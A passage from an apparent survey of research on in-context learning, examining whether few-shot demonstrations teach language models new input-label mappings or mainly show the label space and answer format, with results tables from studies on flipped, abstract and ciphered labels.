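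Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed the nouns from the test items, to test whether damaged demonstrations help a model answer damaged questions. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survived, (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance). For the 32B model on QNLI, this share was 44% with no demonstrations, 56% with intact ones and 59% with damaged ones. Across all the datasets, neither intact nor damaged demonstrations were consistently better. Training on text without nouns did help. RoBERTa, an older model that they fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 77.7% on questions without nouns after this training and 72.8% after ordinary training.

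These results show that the models did not need the nouns in their demonstrations, but not that the inputs were irrelevant. The demonstrations kept their verbs, adjectives, negations and correct labels, so part of the mapping was still visible. The scoring method may also have hidden one benefit of demonstrations. It subtracts each answer's average score over all the test items before choosing the highest, which removes any general preference for one answer. If demonstrations help mainly by correcting such a preference, this method will not detect that benefit.

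*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) destroyed the inputs more thoroughly by scrambling their letters, so that "I like it: positive" became "tkl iieI : positive". The study had identified some attention heads that recognise the label space and others that learn the mapping from inputs to labels. With scrambled inputs, switching off the mapping heads made almost no difference, while switching off the recognition heads was as harmful as before. The label words apparently still indicated which task to do, even though they were no longer connected to the inputs.

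An input also matters more when the output can't be understood without it. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) asked models to write distractors, the plausible wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Leaving the correct answer out of the demonstrations lowered the score for overlap with the reference distractors from 19.69 to 15.57 on one dataset and from 15.08 to 3.61 on medical questions. A distractor has to be close to the correct answer without being correct, and a demonstration that omits the answer can't show that relation.

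### Random tokens in fine-tuned models

Text with no meaning at all can help a model that trains on it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, studied BERT, a model from before the era of prompting, on two tasks. In named entity recognition, the model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. In chunking, it marks phrases such as noun phrases. The training data contained five examples of each type, and the team attached different kinds of demonstrations to the input. The scores are F1:

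| Text attached to the input | Entities, CoNLL03 | Entities, OntoNotes | Chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.71 | 37.37 | 63.17 |
| Correct demonstrations | 46.25 | 40.21 | 70.55 |
| Wrong labels | 46.23 | 39.94 | 70.75 |
| Sentences without labels | 45.74 | 40.29 | 69.94 |
| Random tokens from the whole vocabulary | 41.33 | 39.71 | 69.28 |
| Random tokens from the training sentences | 45.99 | 41.60 | 70.63 |

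On CoNLL03, random tokens from the whole vocabulary kept 72% of the gain, and random tokens from the training sentences kept nearly all of it. Scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 10 points on CoNLL03, so the small differences between the higher-scoring conditions mean little.

The table resembles the prompting results, but Zhang and colleagues updated BERT's parameters and attached the same demonstrations to every sentence in training and testing. The model could therefore adapt to whatever text it was given, including gibberish, whereas a prompted model first receives the demonstrations in the test. BERT also learned its labels from the training sentences, through a classifier that tags each word. This probably explains why unlabelled sentences preserved almost all of the gain here but gave GPT-J and MetaICL little or none.

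The benefit depended on having very little training data. On CoNLL03, correct demonstrations added 17.5 points with five examples per type, 6.2 with ten and almost nothing with twenty. With RoBERTa in place of BERT, they added only 1.9 points even with five. Length also mattered, with random strings half as long as the demonstrations reaching 98% of the full-length score. The extra text may simply improve training on a handful of sentences, so the study provides little evidence about what a frozen model takes from a prompt.

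### What can a gain from unlabelled problems mean?

Later work with long prompts did find a benefit from inputs alone. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested many-shot prompts that listed problems without their solutions, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) reports that this could improve performance substantially. The model can't have copied a mapping from the prompt, because the prompt contains no answers. For a common task such as solving mathematics problems, the likeliest explanation is that the inputs elicit skills the model already has. On this view, a model needs the answers only when the task is truly new to it.

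Unlabelled inputs can also carry information about a new task. Suppose that a task has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and that the inputs of each class scatter around a centre at yμ with the same variance σ² in every direction. If x is an input written as a column of numbers, xᵀ is the same numbers as a row, and I is the identity matrix, then the average of xxᵀ over many inputs is

μμᵀ + σ²I

This average gives the line through the two centres, and so the position of the boundary between the classes. It is the same for μ and −μ, so it can't determine which side is called 1, but a few labels can. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this kind of problem with prompts in which only some inputs have labels, and *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) also combines labelled and unlabelled examples. With film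 reviews, the model's prior could replace the missing labels. The inputs might show that the reviews divide into praise and complaint, and the model has already learned which of these is called "positive". A gain from inputs alone could therefore depend on both the prompt and the model's training.

A third possibility is that the inputs help the model recall the benchmark. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 on four datasets that an earlier check had found in its training data. They took 200 items from each dataset, cut each one in two, and asked the model to supply the second part. The demonstrations were other items from the same dataset, cut in the same way. They counted an exact or nearly exact completion as memorised.

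Without demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items. With 25 or 50 demonstrations it reproduced 18% to 63.5%, and with 100 or 200 it reproduced 24% to 75%. Removing the class labels from the demonstrations made little difference on three datasets, but on the fourth, WNLI, it lowered the rate by 22.5 percentage points at 200 demonstrations. Many WNLI items share a first sentence, and without the label the model sometimes supplied the second sentence of a different item.

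Each of these demonstrations showed a beginning and its ending, so it was a solved example of the completion task even without a class label. Unsurprisingly, then, the labels mattered little. Part of the rise may also come from the zero-shot prompt's lack of an instruction to complete the text. When the prompt included the dataset's name and an instruction to complete the text exactly, the difference appeared mostly in the zero-shot condition.

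Golchin and colleagues then compared memorisation with accuracy on the original tasks. On three datasets, both rose as demonstrations were added, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. On the fourth, RTE, memorisation stayed low and demonstrations reduced accuracy. Each correlation uses only five prompt sizes, and two quantities that both grow with the number of demonstrations will correlate even if neither affects the other. GPT-4 was also more accurate on the items it could reproduce, in nearly every condition, but those items may have been easier for other reasons. The accuracy figures came from ordinary labelled prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how much unlabelled inputs raise accuracy.

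Items written after a model's training can separate recall from the other explanations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 368 such items to study a related question: why models still answer many MNLI questions correctly when the nouns are removed from the test items. All eight models showed the same robustness on new items written in MNLI's style, and less on new items without that style's telltale wording. Memorisation couldn't explain the robustness on new items, because the models had never seen them. Putting unlabelled problems before both old and new items would show whether their benefit depends on the model having seen the benchmark.

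## How much of the gain is answering in the expected form?

When a model writes its answers freely, demonstrations can also raise its score just by showing the expected wording. Without them, it might correctly reply "It doesn't follow" but get no credit because the scoring program accepts only "entailment" and "non-entailment".

### Correct answers that score zero

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured these losses for 36 models on 15 tasks, without demonstrations. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and scored the replies with a program that searched for this pattern. They compared these scores with the verdicts of a language-model grader, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time.

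On open-ended maths problems, the program scored Llama-3 70B too low by 30 points, almost entirely because the program couldn't find an answer in the expected form. On questions about a passage, it found nearly all of Gemma-3 27B's answers but still scored the model 29 points too low, often because wordy answers didn't match the reference. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points and fell about 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models.

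A program can also find the right text and misread it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scorer for maths problems in several languages that treats a full stop in a number as a decimal point. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the scorer would read the correct answer "1.000" as 1.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, proposed a way to measure how much of a few-shot gain comes from repairing such failures. They sort outputs into three groups. An output is outside the label space if it gives an answer the task doesn't allow, such as "neutral" when the only labels are "positive" and "negative". An output is in an unrecognised form if it means one of the allowed labels but uses wording the program misses. All other outputs are recognised, and only these can count as correct.

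They then compare the output for each item without and with demonstrations. In the formulas below, n counts the items that made a given change, N is the number of test items, and "correct" and "wrong" refer only to recognised answers:

label-space power = (n(outside → correct) − n(correct → outside)) / N

format power = (n(unrecognised → correct) − n(correct → unrecognised)) / N

discrimination power = (n(wrong → correct) − n(correct → wrong)) / N

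Every item whose score changes falls into exactly one of the six counts, so the three powers add up to the change in accuracy. Here is an invented example with ten film reviews:

| Item | Gold label | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | nothing |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative | nothing |
| 3 | positive | neutral | positive | label space, +1 |
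| 4 | negative | mixed | negative | label space, +1 |
| 5 | positive | neutral | negative | nothing |
| 6 | negative | thumbs down | negative | format, +1 |
| 7 | positive | thumbs up | positive | format, +1 |
| 8 | negative | positive | negative | discrimination, +1 |
| 9 | positive | positive | negative | discrimination, −1 |
| 10 | negative | negative | neutral | label space, −1 |

Accuracy rises from 4/10 to 7/10. Label-space power is (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1, format power is (2 − 0)/10 = 0.2, and discrimination power is (1 − 1)/10 = 0. The whole gain of 0.3 comes from answers that the program could not mark correct before.

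The formulas classify a gain by the model's answer without demonstrations, which does not always show what caused the gain. On item 3, the model may have known that the review was favourable and needed only to learn that "neutral" was not an option, or it may have been undecided until the demonstrations showed it what counts as positive. Either way, the gain counts as label-space power. If a task used the arbitrary labels K and M, every zero-shot answer would be outside the label space, and even a model that learned the whole rule from its demonstrations would have a discrimination power of zero.

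The line between the groups can also be unclear. When asked whether two sentences were equivalent, ChatGPT replied that "they are not exactly the same". Long and colleagues placed this reply outside the label space, but it could also be read as "non-equivalent" in an unrecognised form.

### What the split showed

Long and colleagues tested four models trained to follow instructions: ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Instruct, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The nine datasets covered sentiment, natural language inference, paraphrase, hate speech, news topics and types of question. Each prompt had five demonstrations, and the scores are averages over five random draws. Llama 2 has no results for the two hate-speech datasets because its safety training kept it from giving meaningful answers. All figures are in percentage points:

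| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination | Gain, gold labels | Gain, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 17.0 | 13.1 |

On average, the demonstrations hardly improved discrimination, but they changed many answers. For ChatGPT, they changed 13% of the recognised answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the models sampled their words with some randomness and the same prompt might have produced a different answer on a second run.

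One dataset, TREC, accounts for much of the label-space power. The task is to classify questions by type, such as "location" or "numeric value", but the zero-shot prompt didn't list the six types. One model classified "What county is Modesto, California in?" as a "Factoid or Exact Answer" question, which is reasonable but not on the list. Only 9% of Mistral's zero-shot answers on TREC were recognised, and its label-space power on that dataset was 57 points. Without TREC, Mistral's average label-space power falls from 8.7 to 2.6 points.

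The published averages also understate discrimination in at least one case. The three powers should add up to the overall gain, but they fall short by 0.4 to 4.3 points. The gap is largest for ChatGPT on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases. Accuracy there rose by 36.3 points, while the share of recognised answers rose by only 11.8, from 88.2% to 100%. Even if every newly recognised answer was correct, more than 24 points must have come from better discrimination, but the study reports 9.5. Without demonstrations, only 40% of ChatGPT's recognised answers were correct, which is worse than guessing. It may have applied a stricter standard of equivalence than the dataset does, and the demonstrations may have corrected that.

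For the last column of the table, the team gave every demonstration a wrong label. Wrong labels still show a model which words to use and where to put them, and the share of answers that became recognisable fell by at most 2.6 points in any model. This helps to explain why most of the gain survived.

ChatGPT's gain on TREC depends on more than making answers recognisable, though. Demonstrations with wrong labels made about 30% of all answers recognisable, as many as gold labels did, but the gain fell from 21.4 to 12.1 points. Lower discrimination power explains about half of that loss. Most of the rest must come from answers that the demonstrations had made recognisable but not correct. The formulas count this as lower label-space or format power, so these two components also depend partly on whether the model chooses the right label.

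Long and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why wrong labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. It can't explain this directly, because those experiments compared the probabilities of the allowed labels, so every answer was recognised.

### Similar examples and matching style

Discrimination improved when the demonstrations resembled the test item. For each test item, the team used a program that measures similarity of meaning to pick the five closest training examples as demonstrations. Average discrimination power rose from 0.9 to 4.2 points for ChatGPT, from 0.4 to 4.1 for GPT-3.5 Instruct and from −1.8 to 2.1 for Mistral, but only from 0.1 to 0.6 for Llama 2. The share of recognised answers hardly changed.

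Part of this improvement may be copying. The closest examples often have the same gold label as the test item, so a model that repeats their label will often be right. When the team allowed only similar examples from the other classes, discrimination power fell to between −1.6 and −16.5 points. A model that attends to similar cases is using the input-label mapping in some sense, but it hasn't necessarily learned a general rule.

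Models' tendency to answer with labels from the prompt can also lead them to wrong answers. When Liu labelled animal descriptions with five nonsense words, small base models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer.

In free text, the expected form includes style. Evaluators often score summaries by their overlap with a reference summary, which rewards similar wording. On a set of chat conversations, five demonstrations raised ChatGPT's overlap score from 25.5 to 28.8. Long and colleagues then rewrote the demonstration summaries in a more formal style, keeping their meaning, and the score fell to 26.7, a loss of over 60% of the gain. The same change removed about 80% of the gain for GPT-3.5 Instruct.

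### Can a written instruction replace the demonstrations?

If demonstrations mainly show which answers are allowed and how to write them, a sentence with the same information should work about as well. Long and colleagues added a line that listed the allowed labels, and compared the average accuracy of four kinds of prompt:

| Model | Basic instruction | Labels listed | Demonstrations | Labels listed and demonstrations |
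|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For three of the four models, listing the labels in the prompt worked as well as five demonstrations. ChatGPT's few-shot gain is 18 points over the basic instruction, but it disappears when the baseline prompt lists the labels.

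Llama 2 still gained 11.6 points from demonstrations when the prompt already listed the labels. But it followed the list less reliably than the other models did. With the list alone, 87% of its answers were recognised, compared with 98% when the prompt also had demonstrations. Much of its remaining gain therefore probably still comes from answering in the expected form. Mistral's remaining gain of 3 points also came with a rise in recognised answers, from 92% to 98%.

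*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) gives theoretical support for treating instructions and demonstrations as substitutes. It proves bounds under which the instruction's influence vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows, provided the demonstrations are consistent with the task.

Newer models often make fewer format errors for demonstrations to fix. *ABCD* (2026) used extraction rules based on those of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that about 98% of most models' outputs followed the requested format. For such a model, demonstrations can add at most about 2 points by making answers easier to extract, so a larger gain needs another explanation. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues recorded large losses on maths and reading questions, so an evaluator can't assume this level of compliance on every task.

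### Does comparing label probabilities avoid the problem?

Comparing label probabilities removes the need to extract an answer, but the model may have been about to write something other than a label. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would get that question right. The allowed answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

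Three Qwen3 models nearly always started by answering the quoted question. In one example, the five allowed numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², and the scorer still computed a forecast from their relative probabilities. The team measured the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three models averaged 0.49. When the team started the models' replies with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62.

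Demonstrations could have a similar effect by making an allowed answer likely at the point where the scorer reads the probabilities. A higher score would then mean only that the model was now answering the right question. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the allowed answers' first tokens, which requires no gold labels. A low total suggests that the score may be useless but doesn't prove it. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" were both extremely unlikely, yet comparing their probabilities still predicted better than chance whether the models' answers were correct.

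### Separate scores for form and task in audio models

*When Demonstrations Fail* scored the form of each answer separately from its content. Piao, Liao and colleagues gave six models recordings and asked them to transcribe speech, recognise a speaker's emotion or gender, or answer general questions about the audio. Each answer also had to meet a requirement, such as using only capital letters, using the JSON data format or showing the reasoning. A program or another language model extracted the answer to score its content, so an answer that broke the format could still be marked correct.

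The study removed written guidance in three stages. In stage 1, both the demonstrations and the test item came with a task description and a format instruction. Stage 2 dropped the format instruction. Stage 3 also dropped the task description, leaving only recordings and correctly formatted answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that met the format requirement in the first two stages:

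| Model | Stage 1, no demonstrations | Stage 1, one demonstration | Stage 1, average of 1 to 8 | Stage 2, average of 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 89.9 |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 40.0 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 78.8 |

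A single demonstration raised Phi-4-Multimodal's compliance with the answer format from 60% to 99%, even though the prompt already stated the format. Task performance stayed mostly flat as the number of demonstrations grew. A scorer that rejected badly formatted answers would have shown a large few-shot gain for this model.

The models followed the format less often when only the demonstrations showed it. Compliance fell by more than 20 points in stage 2 for DeSTA2.5-Audio and Gemini, which had followed the written instruction almost perfectly. Removing the task description as well didn't lower compliance further in most models, and Phi-4-Multimodal's rose to 97%. The researchers had varied the wording of the descriptions and think this variation was distracting.

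Flat task performance in stage 1 is weak evidence that the models can't learn from examples, because the text already explained the task. Stage 3 is a better test, since the models had to work out the task from the recordings and answers. When the answers contained no reasoning, most models did worse than in stage 2, even with several demonstrations. When the answers included written reasoning, performance stayed close to its stage 2 level, probably because the reasoning revealed the task.

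Piao and colleagues then shuffled the answers among the stage 3 demonstrations for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Format compliance and emotion recognition performance didn't change. Gender recognition got worse only in Qwen2.5-Omni, and only with larger numbers of demonstrations. But shuffling two equally common labels leaves about half of them correct, so the gender test is a mild one. Transcription got clearly worse in both models. Transcripts don't come from a fixed set of labels, and once each recording is paired with another recording's transcript, nothing in the prompt shows that the task is to write down what the speaker says.

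In a final experiment, the team blocked the models' attention to either the recordings or the answers in the demonstrations. Blocking the answers reduced accuracy on emotion and gender to nearly zero. Random guessing would have scored about 25% on the four emotions and 50% on the two genders, so the models must mostly have stopped giving usable answers. Blocking the recordings reduced accuracy less, except that Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on gender also collapsed. For transcription, both kinds of blocking did about equal harm. On the two classification tasks, the demonstrations therefore mainly supplied the set of possible labels and the answer format, but the models also made some use of the recordings.

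### Is following the format part of the ability?

For some uses, an answer in the wrong form is a wrong answer. If a company's software accepts only "positive" or "negative" as labels for film reviews, a model that replies "thumbs up" fails at the job. A strict score then predicts how well the model will work for the company, and a gain in format compliance is a real gain. But it doesn't show that demonstrations made the model better at judging reviews.

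The objection is weaker when the score is supposed to measure something other than format compliance. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues call format compliance an important capability but argue that it shouldn't distort measures of knowledge, mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models handle format separately from the underlying ability. In open-weight models that grade other models' answers, the study found a signal for answer quality that didn't depend on the requested form of the grade, and fragile later stages that turned this signal into a rating or a true-or-false verdict.

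For the comparison to be fair, the zero-shot prompt also has to state the expected format. Long and colleagues' basic instruction for TREC never named the six types, so a low score on that prompt mostly shows that the model couldn't guess the dataset's categories.

Sometimes learning the label space is part of learning the task. One of the nine datasets sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology. A model labeled a story about the American politician John Kerry "Politics", which isn't an option. Demonstrations might teach it that this dataset puts politics under "world", and an evaluator could reasonably count that as learning part of the input-label mapping.

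In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% required specific output formats that can be difficult in themselves. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries, to distinguish models that can't do the task from those that only used the wrong format. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), an evaluation of small models on mathematics, counts wrong and unreadable answers separately, although both lower the accuracy score.

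Leaving unreadable answers out of the score can instead make demonstrations appear to reduce accuracy when they only change the format. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024) distinguishes a score based only on answers in the required format from a "true" score based on all answers, whatever their form. Suppose a model answers 100 items without demonstrations. The scoring program can read 60 of the answers, of which 48 are correct, and a person finds another 20 correct answers among the other 40. The strict score, which counts unreadable answers as wrong, is 48%, the score on readable answers is 80%, and the true score is 68%. If demonstrations make all 100 answers readable without changing which ones are correct, the strict score rises by 20 points, the score on readable answers falls by 12, and the true score stays the same.

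## Can a model learn a mapping from the examples that it did not already know?

On a familiar task such as judging film reviews, a model can score well without learning anything from its demonstrations. To find out whether it can learn a new mapping, researchers have to make its prior knowledge useless or misleading. They have replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, swapped the labels, disguised the inputs, and built tasks that no training data could have contained.

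### The case that demonstrations only locate a task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that demonstrations often only point GPT-3 to a task it already learned in training. Their example was translation from French to English. Ten sentence pairs can't teach a model the vocabulary and grammar of two languages, so nearly all the knowledge must come from training.

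If so, a well-written prompt without demonstrations should do about as well. They tried this on two GPT-3 models, which they took to have 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's layout, no demonstrations | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's layout, 10 demonstrations | 25.1 | 27.9 |
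| "French:" and "English:", no demonstrations | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:", 1 demonstration | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:", 10 demonstrations | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence about a masterful translator, no demonstrations | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the "French:" and "English:" layout, ten demonstrations added almost nothing to either model's score. A single demonstration lowered the score, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example as an earlier part of a continuing text. OpenAI had published a score of 38.3 for the larger model with 64 demonstrations. None of these prompts matched it, and Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on the service. GPT-3 could already translate, so the result can't show what demonstrations do for a task it could not already do.

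Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They treat every training document as the product of a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography: name, nationality, occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same inference leads it to complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". For a set of possible concepts θ, the prediction is

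P(answer | prompt) = sum over θ of P(answer | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

Demonstrations work by changing the second factor. If θ* is the right concept and θ a wrong one, their relative weight after n demonstrations is

P(θ | prompt) / P(θ* | prompt) = [P(θ) / P(θ*)] × exp(n × r)

Here r is the average evidence per demonstration, (1/n) log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]. If r is −0.5, sixteen demonstrations multiply the wrong concept's weight by e⁻⁸, about 0.0003. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions become optimal as n grows, provided that each demonstration's evidence about the concept outweighs the noise from joining unrelated examples. Both the inputs and the labels count as evidence, which fits the finding that many models keep much of their gain from demonstrations when the labels are random.

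The proof assumes that the right concept was present in training. If P(θ*) is zero, no number of demonstrations can raise it. Xie and colleagues checked this with small models trained on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with more and longer demonstrations, but the models failed to learn from prompts whose concepts were absent from the training text. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) also treats the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks, and its proof supports a similar conclusion, that the model mostly identifies the task and does little learning.

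A failure after training on five concepts is weak evidence about a model trained on much of the web. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle some new concepts by combining known parts, such as by applying a general operation like copying or reordering to new content. In the theory in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), demonstrations can also retrieve known tasks that combine into unseen ones. If that is right, a task can be partly new, and the distinction between locating it and learning it becomes less clear.

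Other theorists hold that a model does learn from its demonstrations. They argue that a model's computation while reading a prompt works like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters in training, and so fits a rule to the examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still lists the retrieval of stored topics as one of several competing explanations.

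### A definition of task recognition

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the dispute into something measurable. In task recognition, the model works out the task from the inputs and the labels, without using the information about which label belongs to which input, and then applies its prior. Formally, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

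P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model can be given the demonstrations as input-label pairs, or the same inputs and labels as two separate collections. In task learning, the prediction depends on the pairs, and the model learns a mapping that it did not see in training.

According to the equation, if a model only recognises tasks, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations can't change its answers, and swapping "positive" and "negative" throughout a prompt that contains equal numbers of each can't either. Both changes leave the collection of inputs and the collection of labels the same.

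Pan and colleagues compared gold, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and Meta's LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). For the abstract labels, they used numbers, letters or symbols and removed every instruction that might reveal the task. They also randomly reassigned these labels to classes for each prompt, because even digits have associations for the models, which tended to use "0" for negative.

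With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model about 5 points. With abstract labels, small models scored about equally badly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved steeply with more of them. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their gold-label scores. LLaMA 65B stayed below its gold-label score but kept improving. Scores rose less steeply for natural language inference than for sentiment, so the models depended more on their priors in harder tasks.

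A high score with abstract labels requires the model to use the pairs, since nothing else in the prompt connects a symbol with a class. Random-label scores are harder to interpret because the prompt still contains pairs, many of them wrong. A larger model may recognise the task better but also lose more accuracy from the wrong pairs, and these effects could cancel out, leaving scores flat as model size increases. Improvement with size doesn't prove that a model is learning something new either. In the artificial setting of Xie and colleagues, every test concept was in the training data, yet accuracy rose from 60% to 85% as the models grew from 4 layers to 16.

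A model may not have to learn much from abstract labels. If it can already tell praise from complaint, the symbols K and M can stand for the two classes in only two ways, so a single correct example could be enough to show which is right. A task with six classes allows 720 assignments, but the model would still be learning names for categories it knows. Pan and colleagues concede that large models may map the symbols back to concepts from training, which they describe as possibly an advanced form of task recognition.

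*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found the same dependence on model size with labels such as "foo" and "bar". On the inference dataset RTE, Google's PaLM scored around chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and well above chance with 540 billion.

### Can demonstrations overrule the prior?

Flipping the labels is a harder test, because the model has to act against the meaning of the words. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class, and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped. A confused model would have fallen only to about 50%, so the lower score shows that the model used the input-label pairs. It did not fully adopt the reversed rule,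 which would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%.

The original GPT-3 models dropped to about chance but no lower, so the demonstrations had cancelled their prior without replacing it. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training. They used just 100 test items per dataset, which is enough to detect a 68-point drop but not small differences.

Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further to follow instructions, was less affected by flipped labels than ordinary PaLM. Its accuracy never fell clearly below chance, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Yet Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest model size. So a model that does not learn a reversed rule may still be able to learn a new one when the labels have no meaning of their own. Instruction training does not always have this effect on flipped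 labels, since text-davinci-002, part of OpenAI's InstructGPT family, also had such training and still followed them.

Kossen, Rainforth and Gal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim about small models. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, adding demonstrations until the prompt was full. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the flipped rule. The models, including some of the smaller ones, did clearly better than guessing.

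The models remained less certain of their answers with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. Kossen and colleagues measured certainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the labels. The difference levelled off well before the prompt was full, so more demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have removed it. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first but not in the end. When the labels were A and B, the models learned either assignment equally well. They learned these more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations can't fully overcome preferences from training. The evidence for this is strongest for confidence, since a model can give the flipped answer most of the time and still assign some probability to the ordinary answer because of its prior.

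They also changed the rule partway through the prompt, using equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples. The models favoured whichever rule came last. A learner that gave every demonstration the same weight would have given the same answers in either order.

### Who wrote this message?

Results with flipped labels don't rule out the view that demonstrations only locate a task the model has already learned. "Give the opposite answer" is a familiar instruction, and a model might recognise it from the examples. Kossen and colleagues therefore built a task whose mapping can't have been in any training data. They gave the models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked which author had written each one.

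All of the LLaMA-2 models soon did better than guessing as demonstrations accumulated, and the larger ones did best. LLaMA and Falcon models succeeded too. This is among the clearest evidence that demonstrations can supply a mapping, because a model can't have learned two strangers' writing habits in advance. But the models had probably been trained on many texts about authorship and style, and may have learned that punctuation or favourite words can identify a writer. They still had to learn from the prompt which habits went with which name.

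### Disguising the words with a cipher

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, criticise abstract labels on the ground that the inputs remain readable. A prompt full of film reviews labelled K and M still looks like sentiment analysis, so the model can retrieve that task and needs only to match the symbols. Their own test leaves the labels alone and disguises the inputs. It works as follows:

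1. Choose a share of the model's vocabulary to disguise. Leave punctuation and special markers as they are.
2. Sort the words into ten groups by how common they are, and exchange words only within a group, so that a rare word never replaces a common one.
3. For the consistent cipher, give each disguised word one fixed substitute, with no two words sharing a substitute. Apply it to the demonstrations and the test item.
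4. For the inconsistent cipher, disguise the same words, but draw a new substitute every time one of them occurs.
5. In both versions, favour demonstrations that contain the disguised words of the test item, so that the model has a chance to work them out.
6. Subtract the accuracy under the inconsistent cipher from the accuracy under the consistent one.

An invented example shows the difference:

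| Original | Consistent cipher | Inconsistent cipher |
|---|---|---|
| A superb cast. → positive | A gravel cast. → positive | A gravel cast. → positive |
| Superb from start to finish. → positive | Gravel from start to finish. → positive | Ladder from start to finish. → positive |
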